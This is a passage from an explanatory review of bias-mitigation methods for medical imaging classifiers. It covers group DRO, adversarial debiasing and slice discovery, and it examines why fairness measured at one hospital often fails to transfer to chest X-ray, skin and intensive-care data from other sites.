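All of these remedies start from a known shortcut. Alloula and colleagues chose their shortcut in advance, and they could calculate the divergence only because they knew the mix in the test data. They studied only one type of bias, a spurious correlation that disappears at test time, so their results may not carry over to wrong labels or to diseases that look different in different groups.

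Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the examples the first got wrong. It needs no groups in training, but Alloula and colleagues found that its results still depended on the groups used to select the final model. On CheXpert, selecting by sex gave an AUC of 0.791, as good as selecting by pacemaker and label. Selecting by all three gave 0.682, below the 0.740 of ordinary training. The best groups for rebalancing are therefore not always the best for selecting a model. When model selection used no groups either, the method clearly improved on ordinary training only for the digits.

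Slice discovery can suggest groups that nobody has recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a classifier for enlarged hearts on 223,228 CheXpert images. Accuracy was almost the same for men (88%) and women (87%), but it ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups.

Part of that range comes from the method itself, because it forms its groups partly from the classifier's predictions. The worst group consisted almost entirely of images that the classifier had labelled positive, so its 61% accuracy is roughly the share of those patients who had the disease. Other groups are more informative. In one, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

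The researchers looked through the images and noticed that the second-worst group contained many patients with pacemakers. They then trained with group DRO, using only membership of this discovered group. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, without any pacemaker labels in training. Only 200 test images were annotated for pacemakers, so a gain of that size could be due to chance. Several of the other groups matched nothing in the patients' records, so a specialist would have to examine the images to work out what those in each group had in common.

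## Chest X-ray classifiers moved to other hospitals

Developers often train a medical classifier on one hospital's data and then supply it to many others. MEDFAIR included a few tests of such transfers, and no bias-mitigation method significantly beat ordinary training in them. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier that treats two groups alike at its original hospital still does so elsewhere. They trained mainly on X-rays from Boston and tested on five other collections, whose mix of diseases often differed greatly.

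| Collection | Location | Images | No finding | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% |
| ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | not recorded | not recorded |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% |

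The classifiers predicted whether an X-ray showed fluid, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or no finding. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, race, and the combination of sex and race. They compared ordinary training with resampling, group DRO, both kinds of adversarial debiasing, and a method that averages a network's parameters over training. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using 12 settings and three random starting points for each combination of task, patient grouping and method. They also ran smaller studies on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye photographs.

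### Smaller gaps at the original hospital

Yang and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between patient groups in how often the classifier failed to detect an illness. For the three diseases, they used the share of sick patients whom the classifier missed, and for "no finding" they used the under-diagnosis rate. With ordinary training, the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was as large as 30 percentage points.

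A new last layer trained on the frozen features could predict age, race and sex well. Models that encoded more about these attributes tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

Mitigation worked well on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. For enlarged hearts, models given ordinary training had a 20-point gap between the two age groups, and some models trained with group DRO or adversarial debiasing closed it with a similar AUC. This result is more favourable than those of most earlier benchmarks, partly because the gap is measured at one threshold and the AUC across all patients. A method can close such a gap by raising one group's scores, without getting better at recognising disease. In the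 "no finding" task, however, models with smaller gaps between age groups had larger differences in how reliable their predicted probabilities were for each group (a correlation of −0.85).

### Accuracy transferred, but fairness often did not

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, for every combination of task and attribute. Fairness was far less predictable. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, to 0.98, for fluid and age. It was at least 0.5 in eight of the 16 combinations, positive but weak in three, and negative in five, where models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. A small gap in Boston was therefore often a good sign, but a developer could not know in advance when to trust it. The results for race come from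 a single outside dataset, CheXpert, because only it and MIMIC-CXR record race.

The researchers split a gap at the new hospital into parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate)

One "no finding" classifier trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared almost the same share of ill women and ill men on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital, that share was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. These unequal increases account for 3.1 points of the 3.2-point gap between the sexes at the new hospital.

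A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, also found large gaps at an outside hospital when it tested a model on 48 kinds of finding in PadChest. The gap between the sexes was over five points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was over 20 points for 45. Some of these figures come from little more than a hundred images.

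### How a correction can backfire

A model tuned to be fair at one hospital can become unfair at another. Suppose a disease looks fainter in women at hospital A because of its old scanner. Sick men get an average score of 1 and sick women 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier labels everyone who scores above 0.16 as sick. The developers close the gap by adding 0.5 to every woman's score. Hospital B has a better scanner, on which the disease looks the same in both sexes.

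| Share of sick patients missed | Hospital A, men | Hospital A, women | Hospital B, men | Hospital B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20% | 37% | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected classifier | 20% | 20% | 20% | 9% |

At hospital B, the correction creates a gap that the ordinary classifier would not have had. It also causes more false alarms for healthy women than for healthy men. A network can learn such a correction during training without anyone programming it, which makes it harder to find and undo.

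The threshold can cause problems even without a correction. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports tests of classifiers that were trained, and had their thresholds set, on ChestX-ray14. On CheXpert, one classifier still separated patients with fluid in the lung tissue from those without it well (AUC above 0.82), but the share of cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. For another classifier, the share of partial lung collapse cases detected rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. The study gives no results by group, but if scores shift by different amounts for men and women, one fixed threshold will produce different errors for each.

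A change in prevalence alone would not produce the new gaps, because error rates at a fixed threshold do not depend on how common the disease is. But Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and does depend on prevalence. If they also did this for the outside datasets, some of the new gaps may come from the changed thresholds.

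### Choosing a model for an unknown hospital

Developers usually have to choose a model before they see data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that need only data from the original hospital, across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. After discarding any model whose AUC was more than 5% below the best ordinary model's, they measured how much the chosen model's gap exceeded the smallest gap that any model achieved at the new site.

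Choosing the model whose features predicted the attribute least accurately gave the best average result, better than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among training methods, plain adversarial debiasing had the smallest average gap at new hospitals.

The p-values overstate how certain these advantages are. The p-value for the best rule against the smallest-gap rule is about 10⁻⁹³, which a rank test on 42 settings could not produce. It must come from comparing the researchers' 1,000 random resamples of those settings. With that many resamples, such a p-value means only that the better rule wins in about three out of four random pairs of resamples. Medical Xpress (2024) also described the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained with group DRO or resampling.

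Choosing models that encode less is consistent with the proof by Jones and colleagues that removing group information cannot help, because the proof covers only tests on data from the same distribution. The proof also concerns how much the features reveal about the label, whereas Yang and colleagues looked for small gaps between groups among models that were accurate enough. If the best ordinary model had an AUC of 0.85, a model with 0.81 would still qualify, so the rule can accept lower accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap. Some of the reduction in gaps could even be levelling down, since a weaker classifier tends to encode less about patients and to have smaller gaps.

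Theory gives little reason to expect plain removal to transfer well. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, 2026) prove that it can fail as soon as prevalence changes in one group. A sign of disease that reveals nothing about a patient's group when both groups are sick equally often will reveal something once one group is sick less often. Class-conditional removal still works after this change, provided that people with the same label still look the same. In a test on Adult, the dataset of personal records, plain removal widened the gap in equalised odds from 0.28 to 0.40, while the class-conditional version narrowed it to 0.08.

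Plain adversarial debiasing transferred best in the hospital study, although by this reasoning the class-conditional method should have. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target, and suggest that earlier benefits came from incomplete removal, which acts as a mild restriction on the network. If they are right, the success of plain adversarial debiasing at new hospitals is weak evidence that features should be free of group information.

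Some newer evidence supports a link between a model's encoding of demographic information and its performance gaps between groups. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took features from large pretrained models and erased whatever a linear classifier could use to predict age, sex or race. This narrowed the gaps in under-diagnosis between age groups on CheXpert. Because they changed the features directly, their result is better evidence of causation than a correlation across models. However, they trained and tested on the same dataset, so the result does not show that the improvement would hold at another hospital.

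### A causal test for real transfers

Yang and colleagues did not try to establish which mechanism had opened each gap. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, had proposed a test for this. They add the site to the causal diagram as an extra variable and check whether it directly affects the patients' characteristics, the diagnoses or the images. For diagnoses, the test works like this:

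1. Train a classifier to guess the site from whatever causes the diagnosis in the diagram, here age and sex.
2. Use its estimates to weight the patients so that age and sex have the same distribution at both sites.
3. Compare how common each diagnosis is after weighting. A significant difference means that the site affects diagnoses in some way other than through age and sex.

Images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so the researchers' test compared the outputs of a disease classifier instead. With two samples from the same site, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should. It also detected a change the researchers had introduced by removing some young acne patients.

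They applied it to a classifier for 26 skin conditions and an "other" category, trained on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right answer was among the classifier's top three predictions.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
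| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

Testing this classifier in the United States gave no sign of a problem with age. In Colombia, everything the test compared had changed: patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed too. For example, older women with one common benign growth typically had five photographs each instead of three. In the Australian and New Zealand skin cancer clinics, 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. Schrouff and colleagues call such a mixture of changes a compound shift.

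The second case involved a single Boston hospital. A model used health records from general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, and the researchers then applied it to cardiac units. Before any adjustment, its accuracy differed by about seven points between age groups in both types of unit. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but widened it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. The cardiac patients differed in age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments, probably because they had come to intensive care for different reasons, information the model did not have.

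### Mixed and unknown mechanisms

Both studies support the causal account's central claim that fairness depends on the data a classifier is used on as well as on how it was trained. The intensive-care case is especially clear because the same correction to the same model helped in some wards and did harm in others.

These results give much less support to the idea of matching a remedy to a bias. The test can show that diagnoses differ between sites, but not whether the cause is prevalence or annotation. Biopsies had confirmed some of the labels from the skin cancer clinics, while the American labels came from clinicians' judgement. Schrouff and colleagues knew this from the datasets' history, not from the test. A negative result is also weak evidence. The test found no direct effect of the ward on length of stay, but it had to adjust for thousands of treatment variables and may have lacked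 the power to find one.

Correctly identifying a shift between sites may not lead to a remedy. One method with mathematical guarantees uses only inputs whose relationships stay stable between sites, and a compound shift may leave no such inputs. Yang and colleagues faced the same problem with X-rays. Nearly every difference they tested for was statistically significant, but this is unsurprising with so many images and does not show which differences matter. When they equalized disease rates across groups in the test data, some gaps shrank, such as the racial gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained in other tasks. Prevalence therefore explains part of the problem, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

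More varied training data sometimes helps even when the cause of the bias is unknown. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that training on data from several centres improved performance elsewhere. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues added synthetic images to the training data for X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides, which made diagnosis more accurate for under-represented groups, especially on data from new sources. But when Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the American ones, the age gap in Colombia for the classifier's top answer fell only from 11.5 points to 11.4.

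In MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, who helped lead the hospital study, gives hospitals the simpler advice to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train on their own data if they have enough. A hospital can do this without knowing which mechanism has changed, but it needs enough patients from each group and labels it can trust.
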